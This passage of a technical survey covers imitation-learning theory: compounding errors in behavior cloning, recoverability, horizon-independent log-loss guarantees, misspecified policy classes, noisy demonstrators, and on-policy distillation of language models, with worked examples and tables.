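For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE, which replaces the live demonstrator with a simulator. The simplest version runs the policy in the simulator to find which states it reaches, then gives more weight to recorded examples from states that the policy visits more often than the demonstrator did. Because the weights and the policy depend on each other, the algorithm either trains a separate policy for each step in order or alternates between simulation and training, as DAgger does. If the weights are accurate, the gap is at most μHε, where ε is now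 the reweighted error.

ALICE had little room to improve on plain cloning in the standard test tasks. Spencer and colleagues cloned trained controllers from 25 episodes each, and plain cloning came close to the demonstrator on nearly every task. On a simulated two-legged walker, the demonstrator averaged 5,496 points and the clone 5,349. The largest shortfall was on a four-legged robot, where the clone averaged 3,353 and the demonstrator 4,186, but the scores there varied widely. Spencer and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and are a poor guide to harder problems.

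Spencer and colleagues' example of a harder problem is a car whose policy receives its own previous action as an input. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so a policy that repeats the previous action is right at almost every recorded step. In a rollout, however, one mistaken touch of the brake leads to another. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) had attributed such failures to policies that mistake the causes of the demonstrator's actions. Spencer and colleagues reply that the data contain every relevant variable, so a flexible enough policy would learn the right rule from unlimited, varied data. They blame limited data or a limited set of policies, which allow a small average error to concentrate on the few moments that matter, and they treat the failure as ordinary covariate shift.

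They also compare methods on three small environments in which the policy loses 1 point per step in every state but one. The environments differ only in how long the demonstrator needs to get back to that state. FAIL, an earlier algorithm by Sun and colleagues, trains the policy so that the states it reaches at each step resemble the demonstrator's. The table shows how fast the gap grows in the worst case.

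| Time the demonstrator needs to recover | Cloning | FAIL | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | εH² | εH | εH |
| k steps | εH² | εH² | kεH |
| Never | εH² | εH² | εH² |

Each method measures error differently, so an ε of 0.001 is not equally hard to reach in every column. FAIL's advantage depends on the learner being able to return to the demonstrator's states in one step, so the advantage disappears when recovery takes longer.

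### Recoverability when the reward is unknown

μ depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't know. Swamy and colleagues deal with this by considering a whole set of possible reward functions. A *moment* is the average of some function of states and actions, such as the average speed of a car. If the learner matches the demonstrator on every moment in a set that includes the true reward, the two earn the same. Training then becomes a game in which an opponent looks for the function that best separates the learner from the demonstrator, and the learner adjusts its policy to remove the difference.

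They distinguish three groups of methods by what the learner matches and where:

- Methods such as GAIL match rewards along the learner's own rollouts. They need the environment but no further help from the demonstrator, and their gap is at most of order εH.
- Cloning and other methods that use only recordings match action values at the demonstrator's states. Their gap is at most of order εH².
- DAgger and its relatives match the demonstrator's action values at the learner's states. They need both the environment and a demonstrator who answers queries, and their gap is at most of order μεH.

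Their version of μ depends on both the demonstrator and a set of action-value functions. It is the largest absolute difference in value between any action and the demonstrator's, under any function in the set. The choice of set can change μ greatly. For example, suppose a driver scratches the bumper and cannot undo it. If the only possible reward is time spent in the lane, the scratch barely reduces the driver's return. If the set also includes the action-value function for a reward that penalizes every step with a damaged car, the same mistake is penalized for the rest of the episode.

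GAIL's bound seems better than DAgger's and requires less, but the two again measure error differently. Suppose a policy turns into the ditch without an exit in 10% of episodes. If a method compares rewards along rollouts, its ε is 0.1 because the learner is in the ditch 10% of the time, and the bound is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points. If a method measures error only on the demonstrator's states, its ε is 0.001 for the same policy with the same loss, and the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10 points.

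Swamy and colleagues prove a related limit for all three groups. When recovery is impossible, there are problems in which a learner that disagrees with the demonstrator with probability κ in any state has a performance gap of order κH². To keep the gap linear in H, κ must shrink in proportion to 1/H, even if the learner can query the demonstrator.

Matching rewards along rollouts can also require a much harder search than matching action values at given states. If each of two actions always leads to a new state, a 100-step task has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible paths, and the learner has to compare whole paths. Matching action values requires only 100 separate choices between two actions.

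### Limits of μ as a measure

The value of μ depends on the demonstrator as much as on the environment. Suppose the ditch has an exit, but the demonstrator doesn't know it and would go left forever. Then μ is H instead of 2. A demonstrator who knows about the exit and one who doesn't produce identical recordings, since neither ever enters the ditch, so no amount of recorded data is enough to determine μ. A bad demonstrator can also have a small μ. One who always drives into the ditch without an exit earns nothing, so no other action can do worse and μ is 0. The definition in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) excludes this case by also limiting how much *better* than the demonstrator's action another action may be.

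Taking the maximum over all states can make a task look far more dangerous than it is. For example, on a road that passes a quarry for one step in every thousand, an error might cost up to 100 points at the quarry and 2 points anywhere else. Then μ is 100, and for H = 100 and ε = 0.001 the DAgger bound is 10 points. If the errors are spread evenly along the road, the average error costs about 2.1 points and the gap is only about 0.2. The gap can come near 10 only if all the errors happen at the quarry. Ross and colleagues take the maximum only over states that the learner can reach, which excludes quarries far from the route but not this one. The lemma itself avoids this problem because it uses the actual cost of each error.

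For continuous actions such as steering angles, the definition needs a further change, because a learned angle almost never equals the demonstrator's exactly. In *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), it is enough that the demonstrator's action value changes by at most μ per unit change in the action, so small errors lower the value only slightly. Whether this holds with a moderate μ depends on how stable the physical system is.

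Measuring μ on a real task would mean putting the system into many states, taking a wrong action in each, handing control to the demonstrator and measuring the reward lost. Such trials can estimate the average reward lost per mistake, but they give only a lower bound on the maximum, since a worse state may remain untested. Ross, Swamy, Spencer, Rajaraman and their colleagues work out μ for small constructed environments and otherwise treat it as an assumption.

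*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a related quantity, whether the *learner* can get back to demonstrator-like behavior, on simulated walking, navigation and manipulation tasks. Its method, RECON, trains a model of the environment and uses it to predict where the learner's current policy would go in the next five steps from a given state. A classifier trained to recognize the demonstrator's behavior then scores the last three of these steps. A second policy collects data in states where the model is uncertain and the score is high. The scores correlated strongly with what happened in actual rollouts in the simulators.

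The method with the second policy had a 100% success rate on a maze task, compared with 41% for a similar method without it. Its average return on a running task was 594, compared with 421. On a handle-pressing task, its success rate was lower, at 70% compared with 75%. Each result is an average over only three training runs, so the small differences may be noise.

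## Horizon-independent guarantees for cloning with the log loss

One of the two factors of H in the quadratic bound comes from the number of steps at which a first error can occur. Foster and colleagues avoided this factor by asking how often an episode contains any error. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with the log loss does not depend on the horizon if the total reward has a fixed range, the set of policies has a fixed complexity, and that set contains the demonstrator's own policy.

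### Maximum likelihood over whole episodes

The probability of an episode is the product of the probability of its first state, the probability of each later state given the previous state and action, and the probability π(a | s) that the policy assigns to each action. The environment determines the state probabilities, so only the action probabilities change when we compare two policies on the same recordings.

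Cloning with the log loss chooses the policy with the smallest sum of −log π(a | s) over all recorded steps. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, this policy also gives the recorded episodes the highest probability, so the method is a form of *maximum likelihood estimation*. It therefore fits a probability distribution over whole episodes, including their states, although the learner never models the environment.

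To say how close the learned distribution P is to the demonstrator's distribution Q, Foster and colleagues use the *Hellinger distance* D. For every possible episode o, take the square roots of its two probabilities, square their difference, and add up the results:

D²(P, Q) = Σₒ ( √P(o) − √Q(o) )².

D² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when no episode is possible under both. (Some textbooks divide the sum by 2.) If Π is a finite set of |Π| policies that includes the demonstrator's, and the learner has n independent demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy satisfies

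D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

For a million policies, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.034 for any episode length.

The bound does not depend on the horizon because the proof treats each episode as a single observation. Suppose a wrong policy is at distance D from the demonstrator's. The proof divides each recorded episode's probability under the wrong policy by its probability under the demonstrator's, then takes the square root. The average of this number is exactly 1 − D²/2. The episodes are independent, so the average of the product over n episodes is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). Cloning can choose the wrong policy only if the product is at least 1, and the probability of that is at most the product's average. With |Π| policies, the probability of choosing one at distance D or more is therefore at most |Π|·e^(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for D² gives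 the bound.

The steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way. This matters because the learner's next input depends on its last action, and ordinary supervised-learning guarantees fail under that dependence.

Neural networks have continuous parameters, so a set of neural network policies is usually infinite. Foster and colleagues handle such sets by replacing |Π| with a *covering number*, the number of policies needed to approximate every member of the set to a given accuracy. Its logarithm typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for large networks. For a network with a million parameters stored with 16 bits each, counting the possible settings gives log|Π| of about 11 million, and the bound then allows the largest possible distance until there are more than 11 million demonstrations. Trained networks usually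 do far better than such counts suggest, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of demonstrations needed changes with H than for estimating that number.

### From distance to lost reward

Suppose the total reward of every episode lies between 0 and R. For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues show that the rollout gap is at most of order R·D². The version of the argument below gives a constant of 1.

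Take an episode produced by the demonstrator, and let w be the product of the probabilities that the learned policy gives to the actions in it. A policy that gives 0.999 to each of 100 correct actions has w = 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The learned policy produces the same episode w times as often as the demonstrator does. Averaged over the demonstrator's episodes, w is therefore the probability that a rollout contains no disagreement at all. Such rollouts earn what the demonstrator would have earned, and the others earn at least 0, so

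J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ R · (1 − average of w).

The Hellinger distance depends on the same quantity, because D² = 2·(1 − average of √w). Since 1 − w = (1 − √w)(1 + √w) and √w is at most 1, the probability of a disagreement is at most D². This gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ R·D².

With a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the gap is at most about 3.4% of R. If a task gives 1 point for success and 0 otherwise, the success rate falls by at most about 3.4 percentage points. The bound holds even if the policy can't recover from mistakes and a single wrong action loses all the reward, because few rollouts contain a wrong action.

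In the fork example, a policy that took the wrong turn in one episode out of ten lost an average of 10 points over 100 steps. Its average w is 0.9, so D² = 2·(1 − √0.9) ≈ 0.103 and the bound is 10.3 points. The theorem limits how often a policy trained on n episodes will turn into the ditch, but it does not reduce the loss when that happens.

### Why the zero-one loss gives a weaker guarantee

The *zero-one loss* is the fraction of steps at which the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, which is the ε of the quadratic bound. Suppose 1,000 episodes of 100 steps contain 100 wrong actions, so ε = 0.001. The share of episodes with an error is 0.1% if all the wrong actions are in one episode, and 10% if each is in a different episode. A guarantee based only on ε has to allow for the second case by multiplying ε by H, which brings back the extra factor of H.

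In the running example, with a million deterministic policies and 1,000 demonstrations, standard theory guarantees that ε is at most about 0.017. With H = 100, the bound εH² is 168 points, more than the 100 points available. The bound R·D² is 3.4 points for the same data.

The zero-one loss does work in one case, when the demonstrator and every policy in the set are deterministic and training finds a policy with no errors on the recordings. This policy matches every recorded episode from start to finish. A policy that disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction p of episodes matches all n recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The same counting over all policies as before shows that the learned policy's p is at most log(|Π|/δ)/n, or 1.7% in the example. So the guarantee has no extra factor of H, as long as the analysis counts episodes.

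That argument no longer applies once some training errors remain, because the number of wrong actions does not determine how many episodes they spoil. When the demonstrator's actions vary, minimizing the zero-one loss can select the wrong policy even with unlimited data. If the demonstrator turns toward the ditch 60% of the time and toward the road 40% of the time, the policy with the lowest zero-one loss always turns toward the ditch. It earns nothing, while the demonstrator averages 0.4H. The policy with the lowest log loss reproduces the 60:40 split and earns as much as the demonstrator.

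For a deterministic demonstrator, the rollout gap is also at most R times the policy's expected log loss on new demonstrations, *summed over an episode*, because 1 − w is never larger than −log w. Engineers usually report the average per step instead. An average of 0.001 limits the gap to 10% of R over 100 steps, but only to 100% of R over 1,000 steps, which is no guarantee. The theorem implies that n longer demonstrations, which contain more steps, are enough to keep the share of episodes with an error equally low. It doesn't imply that a fixed error per step is harmless on a longer task.

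### Four combinations of reward and policy class

The bound R·D² can still grow with the horizon in two ways. First, R may depend on H. R stays at 1 if the reward is *sparse*, such as 1 point for finishing the task, but equals H if the reward is *dense*, with up to 1 point at every step. Second, the number of policies may depend on H. The complexity of a network that uses the same parameters at every step need not change with H. But if the policy has separate parameters for each step, with |Π₁| possible rules per step, then |Π| = |Π₁|^H and log|Π| grows in proportion to H.

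Foster and colleagues present these possibilities in a table of four cases. The version below adds numerical values for |Π₁| = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000 demonstrations.

| Reward | Parameters across steps | Order of the gap | Bound for H = 100 | Bound for H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (R = 1) | Shared | log\|Π₁\|/n | 0.00034 | 0.00034 |
| Dense (R = H) | Shared | H·log\|Π₁\|/n | 0.034 | 0.34 |
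| Sparse (R = 1) | Separate | H·log\|Π₁\|/n | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| Dense (R = H) | Separate | H²·log\|Π₁\|/n | 2.8 | 276 |

Only the last case is quadratic in H. In the second, the loss grows with H because there is more reward to lose, but the fraction of the reward lost stays the same. Most modern cloned policies share their parameters across time steps, so the first two rows describe them better than the last two.

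This resolves the apparent conflict with the older lower bounds. Rajaraman's dead-end environments give a reward at every step, and the learner has a separate mapping from states to actions for each step, which puts them in the last row. For |S| states and |A| actions, log|Π₁| is |S|·log|A|, so the new bound is of order |S|H²·log|A|/n, which matches Rajaraman's up to the factor log|A|. With a single mapping for all steps, the new bound is of order |S|H·log|A|/n, which matches the linear bound for that case up to the same factor. The example of Ross and Bagnell doesn't conflict with the table either, because it assumes the policy's errors instead of deriving them from data.

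As before, a task whose state never changes within an episode shows that the linear growth in the second row is unavoidable. Suppose the task has two states, one of which comes up in only 1 in n episodes, and the demonstrator's action earns 1 point at each step. The learner knows the right action in the common state but has two equally plausible candidates for the rare one. With probability about 0.37, none of the n demonstrations starts in the rare state, and the learner then guesses wrong half the time. A new episode starts there with probability 1/n, and a wrong guess then loses all H points, so the expected gap is about 0.18·H/n.

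### Demonstrators whose actions vary

If the demonstrator sometimes picks different actions in the same state, the bound on D² still holds, but getting from D² to reward requires a different argument. A wrong action no longer distinguishes a rollout from the demonstrator's, because the demonstrator might have chosen it too.

Two pairs of distributions illustrate the problem. If the demonstrator always goes left and the copy does so 98% of the time, D² is 0.020. If the demonstrator goes left 50% of the time and the copy 52%, D² is only 0.0004, although the copy's probability is again off by 2 percentage points. Had the demonstrator really turned right 2% of the time, the chance of seeing no right turn in 150 visits would be about 5%, so a few hundred visits without one are enough to rule out the first copy. Telling 52% from 50% takes thousands of visits. In general, the difference between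 the two policies' average rewards can be as large as R·D, without the square, which gives

gap ≤ R·√(2 log(|Π|/δ)/n).

In the example with a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, this is 18% of R instead of 3.4%. Halving the gap now takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The bound still doesn't depend on the horizon if R is fixed, but with a dense reward the number of demonstrations needed for a given gap grows as H², even if the policy shares its parameters across steps.

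The fork shows that this can happen. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a fair coin there, and each step on the road earns 1 point while each step in the ditch earns none. After n demonstrations, the recorded share of left turns is typically off by 1/(2√n), so the copy's average reward is typically off by H/(2√n). To keep this typical error at 1 point, the learner needs 2,500 demonstrations for a horizon of 100 and 250,000 for a horizon of 1,000.

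Rajaraman's bound for varying demonstrators shrinks faster because it applies to the average over many datasets, where such errors cancel. Someone who trains one policy on one dataset can't rely on this cancellation.

Foster and colleagues found that the size of the effect depends on how much reward is at stake when the demonstrator varies. Let V*(s) be the demonstrator's average reward from state s onward, and let Q*(s, a) be the same average if the next action is a. Their measure is

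σ² = Σₕ E[ (Q*ₕ(sₕ, aₕ) − V*ₕ(sₕ))² ],

where the states and actions come from the demonstrator's episodes. The gap is then at most of order σ·D, plus a term of order R·D² with an extra logarithm. For a deterministic demonstrator, the chosen action always has value V*, so σ² is 0 and only the smaller term remains. In the worst case, σ is proportional to R.

The table compares three coin-tossing demonstrators, with 1,000 demonstrations and a policy that shares its parameters across steps. The last two columns give the typical size of the difference in average reward between the demonstrator and the copy.

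| What the coin decides | σ² | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward of the whole episode, by one toss at the start | H²/4 | 1.6 points | 16 points |
| The reward of one step, by a new toss at each step | H/4 | 0.16 points | 0.5 points |
| Which of two equally good actions to take | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quadratic factor disappears if σ² grows no faster than H. This holds whenever no single choice of action changes the expected total by more than a fixed amount, which is a two-sided version of the recoverability μ. The number of demonstrations needed for a given gap then grows linearly with H. A demonstrator who passes a tree on either side with equal success easily satisfies the condition, but one who gambles at the start of a long task does not.

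### Whether queries to the demonstrator help

An interactive learner such as DAgger has a gap of order μH·log|Π|/n for a deterministic demonstrator. When μ is small and the reward is dense, cloning with the log loss and shared parameters has a gap of the same order in H without querying the demonstrator. This removes much of the theoretical advantage that interaction had in earlier comparisons.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on the guarantee without further assumptions about the set of policies, even in very forgiving environments. The task with two unchanging states shows why. A wrong action there loses just 1 point if the demonstrator takes over, so μ = 1. But the learner cannot choose its starting state, and querying the demonstrator doesn't help if the rare state never comes up. The expected gap is again about 0.18·H/n. In the task with the coin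 at the fork, each query gives one more toss of the same coin, so a learner that visits the fork once per episode gains nothing from querying either.

Rajaraman and colleagues found that interaction reduces H² to μH when every step has its own table. This is consistent with the lower bound, which rules out only an improvement that applies to every set of policies of a given size. Interaction does help under some further assumptions about the policies, and separate tables are one of them.

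Foster and colleagues discuss several reasons why interaction may still be worthwhile:

- The set of policies may have a structure, like the separate tables, that makes labels on the learner's own states more useful than more demonstrations.
- The demonstrator may be able to give more information than an action, for example by estimating how much reward each available action would lose. A learner can then avoid the costly mistakes first, whereas a recording gives the same weight to every action.
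- The learner can explore. Suppose that the task with two states has an extra action that leads from the common state to the rare one, and that the demonstrator never takes it. A learner that takes it once and asks what to do there knows the whole policy after one episode. DAgger would not look for such a state deliberately, because it only visits the states to which its current policy leads.

The theorem also compares only the worst cases. On an ordinary task, a few labeled recoveries may take less work to collect than the extra demonstrations needed to make an error rare. The theorem does not cover misspecified sets of policies either, such as the linear policies DAgger used successfully in the kart game.

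### Experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about the horizon on simulated tasks, including walking, playing a video game and generating text. In each task, the demonstrator was a trained neural network, and the learner was a network of the same kind with random initial parameters. They recorded n episodes of H steps, trained the learner on the log loss and measured the rollout gap, then repeated this for different values of n and H. They scaled the rewards so that the total did not grow with episode length, which corresponds to the first row of the table above, where the bound does not change with H.

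The walking task was Walker2d, in which a policy moves a two-legged figure forward by applying forces to its joints. The video game was BeamRider, an Atari shooting game with a small set of discrete actions. In both, the gap shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, and for a fixed number of demonstrations it was not noticeably larger in longer episodes. If early mistakes had compounded, the longest episodes should have lost the largest share of their reward.

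This is good evidence that compounding is not inevitable, but the design favored cloning. The learner's network was of the same kind as the demonstrator's, so the set of policies could represent the demonstrator, as the theorem requires. This condition may not hold when the demonstrator is human. Plain cloning had also already done well on Walker2d in the experiments of Spencer and colleagues, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where cloning fails.

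Text generation fits the same framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and the environment appends it. Training a language model to predict the next token of human-written text is cloning with the log loss, so the bound on D² applies to the distribution of whole texts. If the model class can represent the process that wrote the text, the theorem shows that next-token training alone need not make errors accumulate token by token until long outputs become nonsense, contrary to what critics of such models often argue. Because writers vary their words, the slower rate for varying demonstrators applies.

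Foster and colleagues used a Dyck language, an artificial language of brackets, for the experiment. The policy receives a sequence with several kinds of brackets, some still open, and must close them in the right order. A single incorrect bracket makes the answer wrong, and no later token can fix it.

The results here were mixed and did not show the clear horizon independence seen in Walker2d and BeamRider. This does not by itself contradict the theorem, which holds for a fixed policy complexity and reward range. A longer sequence can have more brackets open at once, which may make the correct rule harder to learn, but it also provides more tokens to learn from. Changing the task length therefore also changes the difficulty of the supervised learning problem, and the rollout gap alone does not separate this effect from compounding errors.

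## Where the log-loss guarantee breaks down

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning with the log loss does not depend on the horizon, but it assumes that the set of policies contains the demonstrator's own and that the recordings show the behavior the user wants to copy. In practice, the first assumption can fail because a car's camera misses a gesture that a human driver reacts to, or because a small language model lacks the capacity to match a large one. The second can fail because people make mistakes while demonstrating.

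### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied cloning with a misspecified set of policies. A learner that must choose from the set cannot get closer to the demonstrator than the best policy in it. They therefore look for guarantees of the form

D²(learned policy) ≤ C · D²(best available policy) + an error that vanishes with more demonstrations,

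where D is the Hellinger distance from the demonstrator's distribution over whole episodes. If the ratio C is a constant, a small mismatch stays small in long episodes. If C grows with the horizon, the mismatch grows too, which they call *error amplification*. For the log loss, C can grow in proportion to H even when every policy gives a reasonable probability to every action.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose a car can use only two policies, and it snows in one episode out of 1,000. Policy A copies the demonstrator perfectly on dry days, but in snow it gives each of the demonstrator's actions a probability of only 1%. On dry days, Policy B takes the wrong road at the first fork half the time and otherwise drives perfectly. In snow, it gives each of the demonstrator's actions a probability of 50%. A is better because it fails in about 0.1% of episodes, while B fails in about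 50%.

A's log loss is about 4.6 per step in snow and zero on dry days. For H = 100, A averages 0.46 per episode and B averages 0.76, mostly from the fork, so cloning chooses A. For H = 1,000, A's average rises to 4.6 and B's only to 1.4, so cloning chooses B, even with unlimited data. The longer episodes raise D² from 0.002 to 0.59 because log loss puts no limit on how much a single unusual episode can add to the average.

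Rohatgi and colleagues bound this effect in terms of W, the largest factor by which the demonstrator's probability for an action can exceed an available policy's. In the example, W is 100. C is then at most of order H·log(W)/δ, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If W has no limit, cloning can fail completely, because the loss becomes infinite when a policy gives even one recorded action zero probability.

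A C of 100 increases a D² of 0.0001 to 0.01. For rewards that total at most R, and ignoring constants, the largest possible reward loss then rises from 0.01% to 1% of R if the demonstrator is deterministic, and from 1% to 10% if it is stochastic.

### Better estimators and their cost

The *ρ-estimator*, a method from statistics, reduces C to a constant. It compares the probabilities that two policies give to a whole recorded episode and converts their ratio into a score between −1 and 1. It selects the policy that does best against its strongest rival. In the car example, each dry day counts about 0.17 in favor of A and each snowy day counts at most 1 against it, however long the episode, so A wins at every horizon.

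The recordings thus contain enough information to avoid error amplification, and the obstacle is computational. The ρ-estimator must search for a policy and its strongest rival at the same time, using products of probabilities over all H steps, which is impractical for large neural networks. Rohatgi and colleagues analyze several methods that need less computation. The table leaves out constant factors.

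| Method | Ratio C | Extra cost compared with cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | H·log(W)/δ | None |
| Log loss on separate parts of the data, then a ρ-estimator to choose among the few resulting policies | H·log(W) | Small |
| Log loss with a little of the demonstrator's probability mixed into the policy's | H·log(Hn)/δ | The demonstrator's probability for each recorded action |
| ChunkKR, which learns blocks of K steps at a time | H/K | Data and computing time that grow very fast with K |
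| ρ-estimator | Constant | A joint search over pairs of policies |

ChunkKR works only for a simple kind of sequence model with two possible tokens, in which a fixed set of features determines the probabilities.

The first three methods add up a separate loss for each step, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no such method can bring C below order H in the worst case. Their proof covers any method that fixes the rule for each step in order, without using what the demonstrator does at later steps. Neither unlimited data nor full knowledge of the environment helps. But in the example behind the proof, the best policy's D² is 2^(−H), or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 steps, which is still negligible when multiplied by 100. The result for the log loss itself matters more in practice, because there the mismatch can be large enough to matter.

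For the same simple sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can make C grow more slowly than every power of H, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. This result doesn't rule out a C of √H, and it doesn't apply to a learner that knows the demonstrator's probabilities, as when one language model learns from another.

### Practice in the environment

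A learner that can't copy the demonstrator in every state will make mistakes, and practice in the environment can show which ones hurt performance most. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that practice without asking the demonstrator for more labels. As in GAIL, training alternates between updating the reward function and updating the policy.

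Such practice can be very slow. In the worst case, a learner choosing among |Π| policies needs on the order of |Π| queries, which can be as large as 2^H, even if it knows the reward and the demonstrator reveals the value of any action on request. If the learner knows how the environment responds, it needs few demonstrations. The STILE algorithm then has a gap proportional to the effective horizon times the mismatch of the best available policy, but it compares every pair of policies, which is impossible for neural networks.

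Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add a condition on the set of policies. They compare two averages over the states in the demonstrator's episodes, assuming that the current policy makes all later decisions. The first is the average reward gained by taking the best possible action at each state. The second is the largest average gain that a policy in the set can achieve. The *policy completeness error*, ε_Π, is the largest difference between the two averages for any current policy and any reward function under consideration. For example, a car with a weak steering motor cannot copy a sharp turn, but ε_Π can still be small if braking at the same point gives almost as much reward.

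Their algorithm, GUITAR, starts its practice runs from states in the recordings, which avoids a search through the whole environment. With unlimited demonstrations, its gap satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ H·ε_Π + H²·ε_opt + H·√(ln|𝓡|/n),

where ε_opt is the error left by the practice, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions and n is the number of rounds of training. More computation shrinks the last two terms, but ε_Π remains. For H = 100 and ε_Π = 0.02, misspecification costs at most 2 points. With ε_Π = 1, the bound allows the loss of all 100 points, so a constant ε_Π is not enough for a useful guarantee.

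Interaction therefore avoids quadratic compounding when the available policies include good substitutes for the demonstrator's actions. The ρ-estimator is an offline method with a constant C, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues overstate the contrast when they describe all offline methods as suffering from compounding errors. They acknowledge that their condition does not capture whether any policy can recover from a mistake, so it may not reflect the danger of a cliff.

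They also show that the recorded states are not always the best places to start practicing, because practice in a state the learner can't reach is wasted. States visited by the best policy the learner can carry out are more useful, even if that policy is worse than the demonstrator. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot had to learn from a demonstrator whose route it could not follow. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the more strongly misspecified version of the task, and cloning did poorly throughout. However, the test favored GUITAR because its starting states came from the best policy available to the learner, which a user would not normally have.

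### Demonstrators who slip

Even a set of policies that contains the demonstrator's is not enough if the recordings include unintended actions. In Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, the demonstrator has an intended policy π* but slips with probability η at each step, and the action then comes from a noise distribution ν:

π_η = (1−η)·π* + η·ν.

The demonstrator carries out the wrong action, so the slip also changes the later states. (Adding noise to the executed actions on purpose, while recording the intended ones, is a different technique.)

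Foster and colleagues' theorem still applies to these recordings. It guarantees a policy about as good as the demonstrator *with* the slips, whereas Sriraman and colleagues want one as good as the demonstrator *without* them. They begin with an optimistic case, in which the learner knows η and ν. For each available policy, it calculates what the recordings would look like with the noise added, finds the best fit by the log loss, and then uses the clean version of that policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies, up to a constant factor,

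D² ≤ (1+ηκ) · (1−η)^(−(H+2)) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

For any action a policy uses, the noise picks that action at most κ times as often as the policy does. For deterministic policies, κ = 1. Without noise, the formula reduces to the rate for clean data.

The factor (1−η)^(−(H+2)) shows how many times more demonstrations the bound requires because of the noise.

| Slip rate η | H = 100 | H = 500 | H = 1,000 |
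|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 155 | 24,000 |
| 0.05 | 187 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²² |

Slips do little harm while η is below roughly 1/H, or one slip per demonstration on average. A demonstration contains no slip with probability (1−η)^H, which is about 0.37 at η = 1/H, so the learner needs only about three times as many demonstrations as it would without slips. At higher slip rates, the share of slip-free demonstrations falls exponentially with the horizon.

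Sriraman and colleagues also prove that no offline method can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. Their environment is a chain of states in which one action leads to the next state and every other action to a dead end. If the noise always picks a wrong action, then for η = 0.05 and H = 500 only about one recording in 130 billion reaches the last state. The clean demonstrator would reach it every time, so the learner has to know what to do there, and a single clean recording would have shown it.

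This worst case requires slips that the demonstrator can't correct. On an ordinary road, a driver who swerves and steers back still demonstrates the rest of the route, and the correction is also useful data. The exponential factor is therefore a poor prediction for tasks where recovery is easy.

### Querying the noisy demonstrator

If the learner acts and the noisy demonstrator only labels the states the learner reaches, a wrong label doesn't affect the rest of the episode. Sriraman and colleagues show that D² in this setting is at most of order (1+ηκ)/(1−η)² times the squared distance between the demonstrator's noisy labels and the noisy version of the learner's policy, measured on the learner's episodes. For η = 0.05 and κ = 1, this factor is about 1.16 at any horizon.

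To reduce the distance between the labels, they propose an algorithm called NAIL. It starts with equal weights on all policies, acts with the weighted mixture, and after each episode gives more weight to the policies that best predicted the labels. If the learner knows the noise, then after n episodes the average D² is at most of order

(H/(1−η)) · √(log|Π|/n).

The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows as H². Increasing H from 100 to 500 steps takes 25 times as many episodes, compared with about 800 million times as many under the offline bound with η = 0.05. Some growth with H is unavoidable when κ is unbounded. If κ is bounded, testing candidate policies one after another removes the dependence on H, but the number of episodes then grows with |Π| instead of log|Π|. For a million policies, the factor is 1,000,000 instead of about 14.

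The noise distribution is often unknown. If the recordings show a left turn 60% of the time, they don't reveal whether it is the intended action or a frequent slip. Sriraman and colleagues solve this for deterministic demonstrators by assuming that the noise rate η is at most α and that the noise picks no single action with probability above ρ. The intended action then has probability at least 1−α, and any other action at most αρ. If α(1+ρ) is below 1, the intended action is always the most probable label. Their algorithm NAILGUN, which always takes its most probable action, then has an average D² of at most order log|Π|/((1−α(1+ρ))²·n), independent of the horizon.

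### On-policy distillation

In *distillation*, a student language model learns from a teacher model. Fine-tuning the student on texts written by the teacher is cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates or suggests the next token at each point, so it is a form of interactive imitation. It often works better than fine-tuning, even when both models have the same architecture and misspecification is unlikely to be the reason. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that noise in the teacher's output explains the difference.

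They compared cloning with two kinds of on-policy distillation. In the standard kind, the student samples tokens according to its probabilities. In their own kind, named after NAIL, it always writes its most probable token, as it would in use. They trained the student by gradient descent rather than running the NAIL algorithm itself. Each kind had a "forward" version, which trains the student on tokens sampled from the teacher, and a "reverse" version, in which the teacher scores tokens proposed by the student.

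The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running sum. Teacher and student were small networks, and the teacher was almost perfect until the experimenters added noise. The noise gave it a 20% chance of writing a random digit at each step, and after its first wrong digit, everything else it wrote was random. Only about 0.3% of the recorded solutions, roughly 9,000 out of 3 million, had no errors. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing useful, while both versions of the NAIL variant reached perfect accuracy. Without the added noise, cloning learned fastest, as the theorem of Foster and colleagues would suggest.

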